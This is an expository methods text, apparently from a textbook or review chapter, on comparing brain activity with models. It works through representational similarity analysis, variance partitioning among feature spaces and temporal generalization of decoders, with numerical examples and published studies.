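Representational similarity analysis (RSA) evaluates a hypothesis about a population's geometry using the distances between activity patterns, without a statistical model of how each voxel responds. PCM instead uses the likelihood of the recorded responses. Kriegeskorte and others introduced RSA in 2008, and it became popular for comparing systems whose channels have no natural pairing, such as a monkey's neurons and a network's units. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) set out a modern version in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* and tested it on simulated and real data.

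### From responses to distances

Researchers first estimate an activity pattern for every condition, separately for each run. In fMRI, they usually do this with a regression that gives each voxel one coefficient per condition. They then whiten the noise. They rarely have enough data to estimate the noise covariance between all pairs of voxels accurately, so they shrink the estimate toward something simpler, such as a matrix that contains only each voxel's own noise variance. In recordings from mouse visual cortex, Schütt and colleagues found that dividing each cell's responses by its noise level made it clearly easier to tell which area the data came from. Also accounting for shared noise helped only slightly.

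The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) then lists the distance between every pair of patterns. For the table of cats and dogs, the squared distances are:

| | Bright cat | Dark cat | Bright dog | Dark dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat | 0 | 10 | 5 | 21 |
| Dark cat | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Bright dog | 5 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Dark dog | 21 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Each pair of images has one distance, so four images give six distances and 96 give 4,560. Some researchers measure the distance as one minus the correlation between the two patterns, or as the accuracy of a decoder trained to tell them apart. Schütt and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which correlation distances were harder to relate to decodability, and decoding accuracy was less sensitive than a continuous measure.

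### Why noise inflates distances

If the true difference between two patterns is δ and noise adds ε to it, the expected squared length of the measured difference is

E|δ + ε|² = |δ|² + E|ε|².

Positive and negative errors cancel on average, but their squares do not. Two identical patterns therefore appear to be some distance apart.

This bias depends on the design of the experiment, and it only adds a constant to the RDM if it is the same for every pair. Suppose that conditions A, B and C evoke identical patterns, and that a single measurement has a noise variance of 1 in each channel. If the researcher measures A and B four times each but C only once, the expected squared distance per channel is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5 between A and B, and 1/4 + 1 = 1.25 between C and either of them, so C would wrongly look different from the other two. Conditions measured close together in time can also share noise,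 which makes them look more similar than they are.

The cross-validated Mahalanobis estimator, or "crossnobis", removes the bias by multiplying differences from separate runs. (A Mahalanobis distance is a distance between whitened patterns.) With N runs, it is

d̂_ij = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σ_(m≠n) (x_mi − x_mj) C⁻¹ (x_ni − x_nj)ᵀ,

where x_mi is the pattern for condition i in run m, and C is the estimated noise covariance. Because the errors in different runs are independent, their products average to zero, and only the true squared distance remains.

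For example, suppose two conditions evoke identical patterns in two voxels with independent noise of variance 1, and the measured difference is (1, −2) in one run and (1, 1) in another. The average difference is (1, −0.5), with a squared length of 1.25. The crossnobis estimate is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1. A true distance cannot be negative, but estimates of a zero distance need to fall on both sides of zero to average zero.

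Each term in the formula is also a decoding test. Multiplying C⁻¹ by the difference between the two conditions in run m gives the weights of a linear discriminant, and the term measures how far apart those weights put the conditions in run n. Crossnobis estimates vary more than ordinary distances do, although this matters less with more repetitions.

### Criteria of fit

The researcher predicts an RDM by computing the distances between conditions in the hypothesis's feature space. A hypothesis that a region represents only category predicts a distance of 1 between any cat and any dog, and 0 between two cats or two dogs. If the hypothesis is a network layer, the distances are between the layer's activations. The scores below measure how well three predictions match the RDM above.

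| Predicted RDM | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | Spearman rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0.72 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Brightness only | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Both, equally weighted | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

The voxels respond to both features, but only cosine similarity favors the model with both. Pearson correlation gives a tie, and Spearman correlation favors the model with brightness alone.

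The criteria disagree because they make different assumptions about the predicted distances. Cosine similarity ignores only their overall scale, which varies with the quality of the recording. It treats a predicted distance of zero as exactly zero, so "brightness only" is penalized because the bright cat and the bright dog evoke different patterns. This penalty makes sense only if the measured distances are unbiased. Pearson correlation also ignores any constant added to all distances. It gives "category only" a score of zero because pairs that differ in category are no farther apart, on average, than pairs that don't (the mean is 10 for both).

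Rank correlations use only the order of the distances, so they suit hypotheses that predict which pairs are farther apart but not by how much. The standard Spearman formula favors models that predict many tied distances, as simple category models do. Schütt and colleagues recommend a version that averages over random ways of breaking the ties. It would lower the 0.85 in the table to 0.69 and the 0.43 to 0.34, without changing their order.

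The likelihood used in PCM assumes that both the noise and the activity profiles are normally distributed, but it accounts for how precise each distance is and how errors in different distances are related. For instance, noise in the pattern for the bright cat affects three of the six distances. "Whitened" versions of cosine similarity and Pearson correlation correct for such dependencies, and Schütt and colleagues describe them as approximations to the likelihood with similar statistical power. In the mouse recordings, the whitened criteria distinguished the areas better on average, but not for every area.

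*Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) raises this dependence on the measure as an objection. It argues that different similarity measures match different mechanisms in networks and brains, and that nothing in RSA settles which measure is relevant to object recognition. Researchers can answer part of the objection by choosing the measure based on what their hypotheses predict, before they see the scores.

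### Fixed and reweighted RDMs

A fixed RDM includes a claim about the relative strength of the features. "Both, equally weighted" fails partly because brightness has a larger effect on these voxels than category does. A researcher who expects both features, but has no view on their strengths, can estimate a weight for each:

d_ij = Σ_q ω_q (m_iq − m_jq)², with every ω_q ≥ 0,

where m_iq is the value of feature q for condition i. For the cats and dogs, least squares gives a weight of 5 for category and 10 for brightness.

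| Pair | Measured | Fixed, best overall scale | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright cat, dark cat | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Bright cat, bright dog | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Bright cat, dark dog | 21 | 15 | 15 |
| Dark cat, bright dog | 9 | 15 | 15 |
| Dark cat, dark dog | 5 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Bright dog, dark dog | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |

Reweighting corrects four of the distances but not the other two. It assumes that a voxel's response to category is unrelated to its response to brightness, but voxel 3 responds to both. The two effects add up in the distance between the bright cat and the dark dog, and partly cancel in the distance between the dark cat and the bright dog.

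The choice therefore changes the hypothesis under test. In G = MΩMᵀ, a fixed RDM sets Ω in advance. Reweighting lets the diagonal of Ω vary. An encoding model without a penalty allows any Ω, so such a model would fit all six distances exactly.

Reweighting also makes the choice of axes matter. "Total" and "difference" predict the same fixed RDM as "cat" and "brightness", up to scale, but after reweighting the sum of squared errors is 25 for "total" and "difference" and 72 for the original features. The better fit means that "total" and "difference" come closer to varying independently across these three voxels. Concluding that the region computes them would be an instance of the feature fallacy.

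Schütt and colleagues note that features from deep networks usually need reweighting to match brain responses well. Sometimes this is because of how the responses are measured. In one of their simulations, each voxel averaged the activity of nearby units in a layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and the researchers tried to identify the layer from the voxels. Using some fixed RDMs that didn't account for the averaging systematically led to the wrong layer. Models with adjustable assumptions about the averaging could avoid this error. Comparing a fixed RDM with brain data therefore also tests an assumption about how the scanner measures activity.

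Because weights can be fitted to noise, reweighted models need testing on stimuli and subjects that were not used for fitting. Holding out stimuli leaves far fewer distances for testing. With 40 stimuli there are 780 distances, but if the researcher splits the stimuli into five test sets of eight, only the 140 distances within the test sets count toward the score. Repeating the analysis with different splits brings in some of the other distances.

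### Rivals, stimuli and inference

RDMs from very different systems tend to correlate positively, because physically similar stimuli tend to evoke similar patterns in all of them. Treating a correlation above zero as support for a particular model is therefore another case of the single-model-significance fallacy. Testing against zero is still common. *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of action-related features underlying action recognition* and *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network* both test RDM correlations against zero across participants.

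A comparison can only separate rival models if they predict different RDMs for the stimuli in the experiment. The researcher can check this before collecting data. For the four film clips in the earlier example, the RDMs predicted by genre and by visual energy correlate at 0.75. Adding the slow action clip and the frantic comedy lowers the correlation to −0.11. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte went further and constructed "controversial stimuli", images for which different models make contrasting predictions.

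The noise ceiling for RSA has a lower and an upper bound, as in PCM. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* describes a typical calculation, which correlates each person's RDM with the group's mean RDM. The mean excludes that person for the lower bound and includes them for the upper bound. Researchers cannot reject a model if its score is not significantly below the lower bound, but with noisy data, several incompatible models may score this well.

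Statistical tests also have to allow for differences between stimuli if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the stimuli tested. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then drew a smaller set of stimuli for each experiment. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects should have found a false winner 5 percent of the time, but with 40 subjects they did so up to 60 percent of the time. One model usually has a small advantage on any particular set of stimuli by chance, and testing more subjects only measures that advantage more precisely.

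The solution is to treat the stimuli as a random sample too. In a bootstrap, the researcher repeatedly draws stimuli from the experiment's own set with replacement and recalculates the scores, then uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. Distances between a stimulus and its own duplicate have to be left out, because every model would correctly predict them to be zero. To generalize to new subjects as well, the researcher can resample both at once, but this counts the measurement noise three times. Schütt and colleagues correct for it with

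V = 2(V_subjects + V_stimuli) − V_both,

where each V on the right is the variance from one kind of bootstrap. If subjects contribute a variance of 1, stimuli 2 and noise 1, the correct total is 4. The three bootstraps give about 2, 3 and 6, and 2(2 + 3) − 6 is 4.

In the AlexNet simulations, the corrected estimate was accurate with at least 20 subjects and 40 stimuli. A wrong layer significantly outperformed the true one in only 0.3 percent of cases. Sampling stimuli at random conflicts somewhat with choosing them to separate rival models. If a researcher selects controversial images, the bootstrap supports conclusions about images selected in the same way, not about natural images in general.

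### Confounded stimuli and similar RDMs

Two systems can have similar RDMs even if they respond to different features of the stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) describe one system that represents how surfaces reflect light and another that represents shape. Because balloons and light bulbs are both glossy and round, and dogs are neither, the two systems would produce much the same RDM for these stimuli.

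They first showed this with two simple functions applied to points in a plane. In one system, the similarity of two points depended on the straight-line distance between them, and in the other, on the angle between them as seen from the origin. The similarities in the two systems were highly correlated for a dataset with 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1). The correlation was low when the clusters were centered on (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin.

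The next study used photographs from ten categories. The researchers trained one network on the ordinary photographs and others on copies with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The networks trained on these copies classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and performed close to chance when it was absent. In one version, the researchers arranged the pixel positions so that the distances between them correlated at more than 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. When the test photographs contained the pixel, the RDMs of networks trained with this arrangement matched the ordinary network's RDM almost as well as a second ordinary network's would. Networks trained with other arrangements matched it much less closely.

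Dujmović and colleagues then compared their networks with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex in two macaques, using 3,200 images in eight categories and replacing the pixel with a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' RDM as well as a network trained normally on natural images did. In the last study, which used 92 test images and human IT data, they placed the pixels for animate categories near each other, and likewise those for faces, without fitting the positions to the brain data. Averaged over five such arrangements, the score again equaled that of a normally trained network, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

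This is good evidence that two systems can have a high RSA score without using the same features. It is weaker evidence that published comparisons between brains and networks are wrong. In the macaque study, the researchers designed the confound to match the monkeys' neural data. The human study is more troubling, because its confound had to match only the broad grouping of categories, which many natural features probably share. But the monkeys and the people had seen the original images, without patches or pixels. The networks that relied on the patch scored low when they were given the images the monkeys had seen, so an ordinary RSA, which uses the same images for both systems, would have found little similarity. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether confounds explain the findings of existing studies.

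One reply is that better stimulus sets and more models solve the problem. A researcher who suspects reflectance can include a reflectance RDM as a rival model and add matte balloons or glossy dogs to separate reflectance from shape. Dujmović and colleagues recommend more varied datasets, controlled experiments and controversial stimuli. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2024), they again urge researchers to manipulate images on theoretical grounds. They object less to RSA when each predicted RDM comes from an explicit hypothesis. They mainly criticize its use to compare a brain with a complex network, where nobody knows which features produce either RDM.

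The reply works only for confounds that someone has thought of. Natural images have too many features to rule out every other confound, and an encoding model would face the same difficulty. An earlier version of the critique, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), treats RSA as a benchmark that can be used to reject models but may mislead when used to select them.

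A rejection also needs careful interpretation, because two networks can compute the same function with different RDMs. If a network consists of two linear layers with weights W₁ and W₂, replacing these with W₁A and A⁻¹W₂ leaves every output unchanged for any invertible A. But unless A is a rotation or only changes the overall scale, it can alter the relative distances between patterns in the middle layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports that, in such networks, RSA reliably reflected similarity of function only when further constraints forced each function to have a unique similarity matrix. Without those constraints, the correlation between two networks' matrices fluctuated unpredictably as their weights changed, even though their functions stayed the same.

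## Dividing explained variance among competing feature spaces

When two encoding models with different features both predict a voxel's responses well, they may explain the same variance, or each may explain some that the other misses. Researchers can't tell which from the separate scores, so they also fit a joint model with both sets of features, a method called variance partitioning. If the joint model predicts no more accurately than the better single model, the other model's features explain no additional variance.

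### Fitting every combination

With two feature spaces, A and B, the researcher fits three encoding models: one with the features of A, one with the features of B, and one whose feature matrix contains the columns of both. All three predict the same held-out responses, with scores R²_A, R²_B and R²_AB. Subtraction then gives

unique to A = R²_AB − R²_B,

unique to B = R²_AB − R²_A,

shared = R²_A + R²_B − R²_AB.

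Suppose feature space A explains 0.30 of the variance, feature space B explains 0.25 and the joint model explains 0.40. Removing A from the joint model lowers the explained variance from 0.40 to 0.25, so A's unique variance is 0.15. Removing B lowers it to 0.30, so B's unique variance is 0.10. The remaining 0.15 is shared, meaning either space can predict it.

The division depends on the stimuli as well as on the voxel. In the earlier example of four film clips, genre explained 0.90 of the variance and visual energy explained all of it, so the shared part is 0.90 and visual energy uniquely explains 0.10. Adding the slow action clip and the frantic comedy changes the shared part to 0.10 and the part unique to visual energy to 0.90, although the voxel responds to visual energy with both sets of clips.

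Three spaces require seven models (each space alone, each pair, and all three together), which yield seven parts. For example,

unique to A = R²_ABC − R²_BC,

shared by A and B but not C = R²_AC + R²_BC − R²_C − R²_ABC,

shared by all three = R²_A + R²_B + R²_C − R²_AB − R²_AC − R²_BC + R²_ABC.

Swapping the letters gives the others. The part shared by all three spaces is usually harder to estimate than a unique part because it combines seven scores, each with its own sampling error, while a unique part needs only two. The number of models also grows quickly with the number of spaces, and six spaces require 63 models.

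*Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, a 2023 survey, lists a residual approach as an alternative. The researcher first predicts A's features from B, then fits the encoding model using only the part of A that B could not predict. With plenty of data and no regularization penalty, the model's score equals the unique variance of A.

### When the shared part is negative

The variance shared by two feature spaces can come out negative, although researchers often draw the parts as overlapping circles, which suggests otherwise. If space A explains 0.30 of the variance, space B explains 0.20 and the joint model explains 0.60, the shared part is 0.30 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.10. The unique parts are 0.40 for A and 0.30 for B, so each space adds more to the other than it explains alone.

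This happens when each space partly masks the other's effect. Suppose each space has one feature, both features raise the response, and their correlation across the stimuli is −0.17. When A's feature is high, B's tends to be slightly low, so a model with only one of them underestimates its effect. The joint model separates the two effects and, with these numbers, explains 0.60 of the variance. Suppression, which gave uninformative voxels large decoder weights in the earlier examples, works similarly.

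The shared part therefore increases with overlap between the spaces and decreases with suppression. When the spaces have many features, both can occur at once and cancel out, so a shared part near zero does not prove that the two spaces predict separate parts of the response.

Sampling error can also produce negative values. A joint model may overfit and score lower on held-out data than one of the smaller models it contains, which makes the unique variance of the added space negative. In *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing* (2017), de Heer, Huth and colleagues saw this most often when they combined a very large feature space with a small one. They treated every negative part as an error and adjusted the scores by the smallest amount that made all parts zero or greater. In simulated data, this correction made the estimates more accurate.

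The correction would also remove real suppression. In the example above, it would change the scores from 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60 to 0.33, 0.23 and 0.57, making the shared part zero. If a negative part recurs in new data, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and the uncorrected numbers are more informative.

### A separate penalty for each space

Large feature spaces need a penalty on their weights, and the choice of penalty can distort how explained variance is divided among the spaces. A space with many weak features usually needs a heavy penalty, while a space with a few strong features needs a light one. A single ridge penalty in a joint model is a compromise between the two.

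Suppose feature spaces A and B are uncorrelated and explain 0.30 and 0.25 of the variance when each has its own best penalty. Their joint score should be 0.55. If the joint model's penalty suits B but halves the weights of A, then A's contribution falls to 0.225, because predictions of half the right size leave a quarter of that variance unexplained. The joint score is then 0.475, and subtracting it from 0.55 gives a shared part of 0.075, even though A and B do not overlap. The unique parts of A and B are also each 0.075 too small.

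Banded ridge regression avoids the compromise by giving each space its own penalty. It finds the weights that minimize

‖Y − Σ_b X_b W_b‖² + Σ_b α_b ‖W_b‖²,

where Y contains the responses, X_b the features of space b, W_b their weights, and α_b the penalty for that space. As *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) explains, a researcher can get the same predictions by dividing each X_b by √α_b and running ordinary ridge regression with a penalty of 1. A heavy penalty thus amounts to scaling a space down before the fit. In the terms of pattern component modeling, ordinary ridge regression fixes the relative strength of the spaces in advance, while banded ridge regression estimates it, as a component model does.

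*Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* describes a search over 18 penalties for each of two spaces, or 324 combinations for every voxel. Such a grid soon becomes impractical with more spaces. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) reports a random search of up to 1,000 combinations, including some that scale a space to zero. Even so, a space sometimes improved predictions on the validation data but worsened them on the test data, so the researchers still needed a correction for joint models that scored below smaller ones.

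### Assigning the shared part

Subtraction leaves the shared variance unassigned. Some researchers prefer a single number for each space, with the numbers adding up to the joint score. Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide this by averaging the gain from adding a space over every order in which the spaces could enter the model. For two spaces,

Shapley value of A = ½[R²_A + (R²_AB − R²_B)].

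When A explains 0.30 of the variance, B explains 0.25 and the two together explain 0.40, the value of A is ½(0.30 + 0.15) = 0.225, which is its unique variance (0.15) plus half of the shared variance (also 0.15). With more spaces, each shared part is split equally among the spaces that share it, so the calculation still requires fitting a model for every combination of spaces.

The product measure needs only the joint model. That model's prediction ŷ is a sum of one term per space, so the score can be divided in the same way:

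share of A = Σ ŷ_A(2y − ŷ) / Σ y²,

where ŷ_A is the term that A contributes and y is the response minus its mean. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) describes such an analysis of responses to films, with social features, written descriptions and visual features as the three spaces.

The table compares the methods for spaces with one feature each, fitted without a penalty. Each pair of numbers gives A first, then B.

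| Scores of A, B and both | Unique parts | Shared | Shapley values | Product measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.25, 0.40 | 0.15, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.225, 0.175 | 0.23, 0.17 |
| 0.30, 0.20, 0.60 | 0.40, 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.25 |
| 0.30, 0.00, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.35, 0.05 | 0.40, 0.00 |

The methods nearly agree in every row except the last, where B is unrelated to the response but improves the joint model by correcting for an irrelevant part of A. In that row, the product measure assigns B no explained variance, and the Shapley value assigns it half of B's unique variance.

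The Shapley value and the product measure both divide shared variance by convention, since the neural responses don't show how much of it belongs to each space. A space can get a sizable Shapley value even if it explains no unique variance. With banded ridge regression, the product measure also depends on the penalties. If spaces A and B are nearly interchangeable and the search happens to penalize B heavily, A gets almost all the variance that either could have explained. *Task-conditioned probing of instruction-tuned multimodal LLMs* (2025) presents a decomposition over feature spaces as a way to identify which instruction to a model contributes most to predicting a brain region. Representations that one model produces under different instructions probably overlap a great deal, so a researcher would also want to know how much variance each explains uniquely before concluding that one instruction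 contributes most.

### Three accounts of the scene areas

The parahippocampal place area, the retrosplenial complex and the occipital place area are three regions of the human brain that respond more to places than to objects. Researchers had variously argued that these regions represent simple image statistics, the spatial layout of a scene, or the kinds of things in it. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, turned each account into a feature space and compared the three spaces on the same data.

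Four people looked at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes during fMRI. The researchers fitted their models to 1,260 of these, each shown twice, and tested them on the other 126, each shown 12 times. The first feature space had nine measures of Fourier power: the overall level, plus coarse and fine detail at each of four orientations. The second had five levels of distance to the main content of the scene, as judged by human raters. The third had 19 labels for categories such as furniture, sky and land mammals. Because there were only 33 features, the researchers could fit the models without a regularization penalty, which would have complicated variance partitioning.

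Each model's weights seemed to support that model's hypothesis. The scene areas responded more to distant than to near content, more to buildings and landscapes than to people and animals, and, less consistently, more to horizontal and vertical contrast than to diagonal contrast. But the category model also gave fruit and vegetables a positive weight in V1. V1 is unlikely to represent fruit, so the weight probably reflects higher contrast in those photographs.

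A feature's weight can include the effect of a correlated feature that the model omits, as with the face-selective voxel described earlier. In the first row of the table above, with all variables scaled to a variance of 1, the weight on A is 0.55 when A is the only feature and 0.42 when B is also in the model. Including both features does not always correct the problem. If two features are identical, ridge regression with a single penalty gives them equal weights, even if the brain uses only one.

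All three models predicted responses in the scene areas well. The category model was the most accurate in two of them, but in the retrosplenial complex it was not significantly better than the distance model (p = 0.14). Variance partitioning showed that most of the variance any one model explained in these areas was also explained by the other two. Only the category model explained any unique variance there. The method could separate the models elsewhere, since only the Fourier power model explained unique variance in V1, and only the category model did in an area that responds to faces.

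The overlap was large even though features from different spaces had an average absolute correlation of only 0.11. To find out why, Lescroart and colleagues simulated responses to the same photographs. Each model explained unique variance when the simulation used partly random weights, but the models shared most of the variance when it used weights estimated from the scene areas. The features that drive these areas, such as sky, buildings and great distance, tend to occur together in photographs. A low average correlation between two feature spaces therefore does not guarantee that researchers can tell them apart in a given region.

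Lescroart and colleagues concluded that they had no good basis for favoring any of the three accounts. The categories alone explained unique variance, but this shows only that the category labels contain something relevant that nine measures of contrast and a distance rating miss. The much larger shared variance could come from any of the three.

To assign the shared variance, researchers would need photographs in which the features occur separately, such as distant scenes without a thin horizon line. Lescroart and colleagues advise against removing a feature by filtering the images, because nonlinear processing in the visual system can reintroduce the removed frequencies. They suggest searching large image collections for natural photographs whose features vary widely but are less correlated. Some of the correlations in their set were probably accidents of selection. For example, 32 of the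 62 photographs with fruit or vegetables were extreme close-ups.

### Poor measurement and good substitutes

Another problem is that the distance space reduced each scene to one of five steps for its "main content". The raters' judgments correlated with one another at about 0.85. If the scene areas represent distance in more detail than this, the distance space would leave part of their response to distance unexplained, and well-chosen category labels could account for that part.

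Unique variance can be misleading when one feature is measured less accurately than another. Suppose a region responds only to A, and the measured values of A have a correlation of 0.8 with the true values. B is measured perfectly and has a correlation of 0.9 with the true A. The explained variance is then 0.64 for the measured A, 0.81 for B and 0.86 for both together. The unique variance is 0.05 for A and 0.22 for B, so B appears to be more important even though it has no effect on the region.

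Better stimuli would help here too, because they could weaken the link between A and B. Without them, the researcher would have to measure A more accurately or know how large its measurement error is. Neither a noise ceiling nor a significance test would reveal the mistake, because B does predict the responses better.

### Sound, articulation and meaning in speech

In the study by de Heer and colleagues, the three feature spaces were easier to separate. Seven people listened to ten autobiographical stories of 10 to 15 minutes each during fMRI. The researchers also played them an eleventh story twice and used it for testing. The spectral space had 80 features for the energy at different sound frequencies. The articulatory space had 22 for how the speaker forms each speech sound, such as with both lips. The semantic space had 985 for how often each word occurs near common words in a large body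 of text.

The full model included each feature at four time delays, so it had 4,348 weights per voxel and only 3,737 time points to estimate them from. The researchers used a single ridge penalty for each combination of spaces. They also tried a joint model that kept each space's own penalty and got similar results, so the distortion described above was probably small.

The table gives the average noise-corrected correlations between predicted and measured responses for left-hemisphere voxels that responded reliably to the stories.

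| Region | Spectral | Articulatory | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory cortex | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Speech-related premotor cortex | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Broca's area | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Rest of the cortex | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The three feature spaces have almost equal scores in auditory cortex, but they did not all predict the same thing. Variance partitioning showed that the spectral and semantic spaces shared little variance there. In both hemispheres of all seven people, the variance unique to the spectral space was centered closest to the midline of the brain, the variance unique to the semantic space was centered farthest from it, and the variance unique to the articulatory space was centered between them. This arrangement, which the scores in the table could not have revealed, is good evidence for a progression from sound to meaning.

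Articulatory features explained little unique variance outside auditory cortex, and even within it, the other feature spaces could explain much of the same variance. Articulation might be an intermediate step that overlaps with the steps before and after it. The overlap might also come from correlations between features in natural speech, or from fMRI being too slow to capture the rapid changes that distinguish articulatory features from the others.

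A feature space's unique variance depends on which other feature spaces are in the model. The semantic features explained unique variance in auditory cortex, but other properties of the stories that vary with meaning could have produced it. Arousal was one candidate, but it would presumably affect the whole region alike, and voxels there differed in the meanings they responded to about as much as voxels in other regions did. The model did not include intonation, which could still explain some of the variance.

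Changing one of the competing feature spaces can also change how the explained variance is divided. *Phonemic segmentation of narrative speech in human cerebral cortex* (2023) used single speech sounds together with sequences of two and three. With this richer feature space, speech sounds predicted activity in large areas that earlier work had linked to word retrieval and meaning. However, a sequence of three sounds often narrows down the word, so some of the predicted activity may reflect information about words rather than sounds.

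### Language models and interpretable features

Researchers now also use variance partitioning to find out why artificial networks predict brain activity so well. In *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues (2025) studied Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM, three networks trained on large amounts of recorded speech. The brain data came from 1,268 electrodes in nine epilepsy patients who listened to 30 minutes of a podcast. The competing feature space combined six sets of interpretable features, covering acoustics, the presence of speech, speech sounds, grammar and meaning. The researchers fitted the joint models with banded ridge regression.

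The interpretable features could account for more than 95 percent of the variance that the networks' earliest layers explained, and for more than 75 percent in the latest layers. The networks' unique variance grew with depth and with the size of the network. The interpretable features had unique variance too, and adding them to Whisper's best layer raised the average correlation with the recordings from 0.073 to 0.085. (These averages are low because most of the electrodes were outside the areas that respond to speech. The best electrodes reached about 0.7.)

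Shimizu and colleagues conclude that simple features account for most of the match between speech networks and the brain. The features are interpretable, but some are not simple. To describe meaning, the researchers had GPT-4, a large language model, answer 56 yes-or-no questions about every word, with three different amounts of context. The competing feature space therefore depends partly on what another network has learned about language. Still, the result shows that interpretable features can also predict most of the brain activity that the speech networks predict.

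In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) instead divided the features inside a language model. They used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. GPT-4 sorted the features into types such as semantic, syntactic and lexical, and human annotators checked a sample. In fMRI data from eight people who listened to 27 stories, the semantic features alone reached 94 percent of the peak encoding performance. The other types might also score well on their own, so the remaining 6 percent is not a measure of their contribution. Guo and colleagues estimated the shared variance at about 22 percent. Some of that overlap could be a product of the fitting, because they chose one penalty for each subset of features rather than one for each type within the full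 model.

A researcher comparing a feature space with one specific rival may need only one subtraction. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, 2026) tested what a language model's sparse features add to surprisal, a measure of how improbable the words of a sentence are. Eight people listened to 200 sentences during fMRI. The sparse features substantially improved predictions in voxels that distinguished abstract from concrete sentences, but added nothing significant to surprisal in voxels that responded most to hard sentences.

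Surprisal succeeded in the first group partly because of how the researchers chose the voxels, since earlier work on the same data had already linked those responses to surprisal. The difference between brain regions is more informative. In three data sets, surprisal alone did relatively well in frontal language areas, while temporal areas depended more on the other features. Lepori and colleagues kept surprisal in every version of the regression that tested the two groups of voxels, so the comparison shows what the sparse features add to surprisal but not the reverse.

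## Testing decoders across time

Most of the studies described so far reduce each condition to a single activity pattern, partly because fMRI is too slow to follow a response as it unfolds. Implanted electrodes, electroencephalography (EEG, which measures voltages on the scalp) and magnetoencephalography (MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head) can record a new pattern every few milliseconds. A researcher can train a separate decoder at each moment and plot accuracy over time to see when a variable is decodable. But steady accuracy could come from one lasting pattern or from a series of different patterns that each carry the variable briefly.

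### The temporal generalization matrix

*Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes temporal generalization, a method for distinguishing these cases. The researcher trains a decoder at each time point, tests it at all of them, and arranges the scores in a square matrix. Each row is a training time and each column a test time, so the diagonal contains the scores of decoders tested at their own training times. As in ordinary cross-validation, the test trials must not have been used for training, even when the test time differs from the training time.

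The next table shows one row of the matrix, for a decoder trained at 100 milliseconds (ms), under three idealized codes. Under all three codes, a new decoder trained at each time point always scores 84 percent.

| Test time | Sustained code | Chain of codes | Reactivated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 200 ms | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 300 ms | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| 400 ms | 84% | 50% | 84% |

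In the full matrix, a sustained code produces a square of high scores, and a chain of successive codes produces a narrow band along the diagonal. A reactivated code adds patches away from the diagonal, where the early pattern returns.

Responses to unexpected sounds can take either of the first two forms. In *Two Distinct Dynamic Modes*, King, Gramfort and colleagues (2014) recorded MEG while people listened to sequences of five sounds. When the last sound differed from the four before it, decoders could detect the change from about 100 to 400 ms after that sound began. Each decoder worked only near its own training time, although researchers had traditionally treated this "mismatch response" as a single event. When the sequence as a whole was unexpected, the matrix showed a sustained state lasting several hundred milliseconds.

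*Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing* reports that object decoding peaked at around 120 and 200 ms, and that decoders trained at one peak did not generalize to the other. There was some evidence that decoders from the earlier peak worked again between 350 and 500 ms, a possible case of reactivation.

### How far a code has turned

Real matrices also contain scores between chance and those on the diagonal. To see why, suppose two units respond to two classes of stimuli with average patterns of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each unit has independent noise with a variance of 1. The averages are two standard deviations apart, written d′ = 2. The best decoder uses the sign of the first unit's response and has an accuracy of Φ(d′/2) = Φ(1), or 84 percent, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

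Now suppose that the two averages later turn by an angle θ around their midpoint, to (cos θ, sin θ) and (−cos θ, −sin θ). The old decoder still uses only the first unit, so its accuracy becomes

Φ((d′/2) cos θ).

After a turn of 60 degrees, the averages differ by 1 along the old direction, and the old decoder scores Φ(0.5), or 69 percent. After 90 degrees, the old decoder is at chance. A newly trained decoder still scores 84 percent, because the distance between the averages has not changed.

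| Turn | Fresh decoder | Old decoder | One decoder trained on both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 60° | 84% | 69% | 81% |
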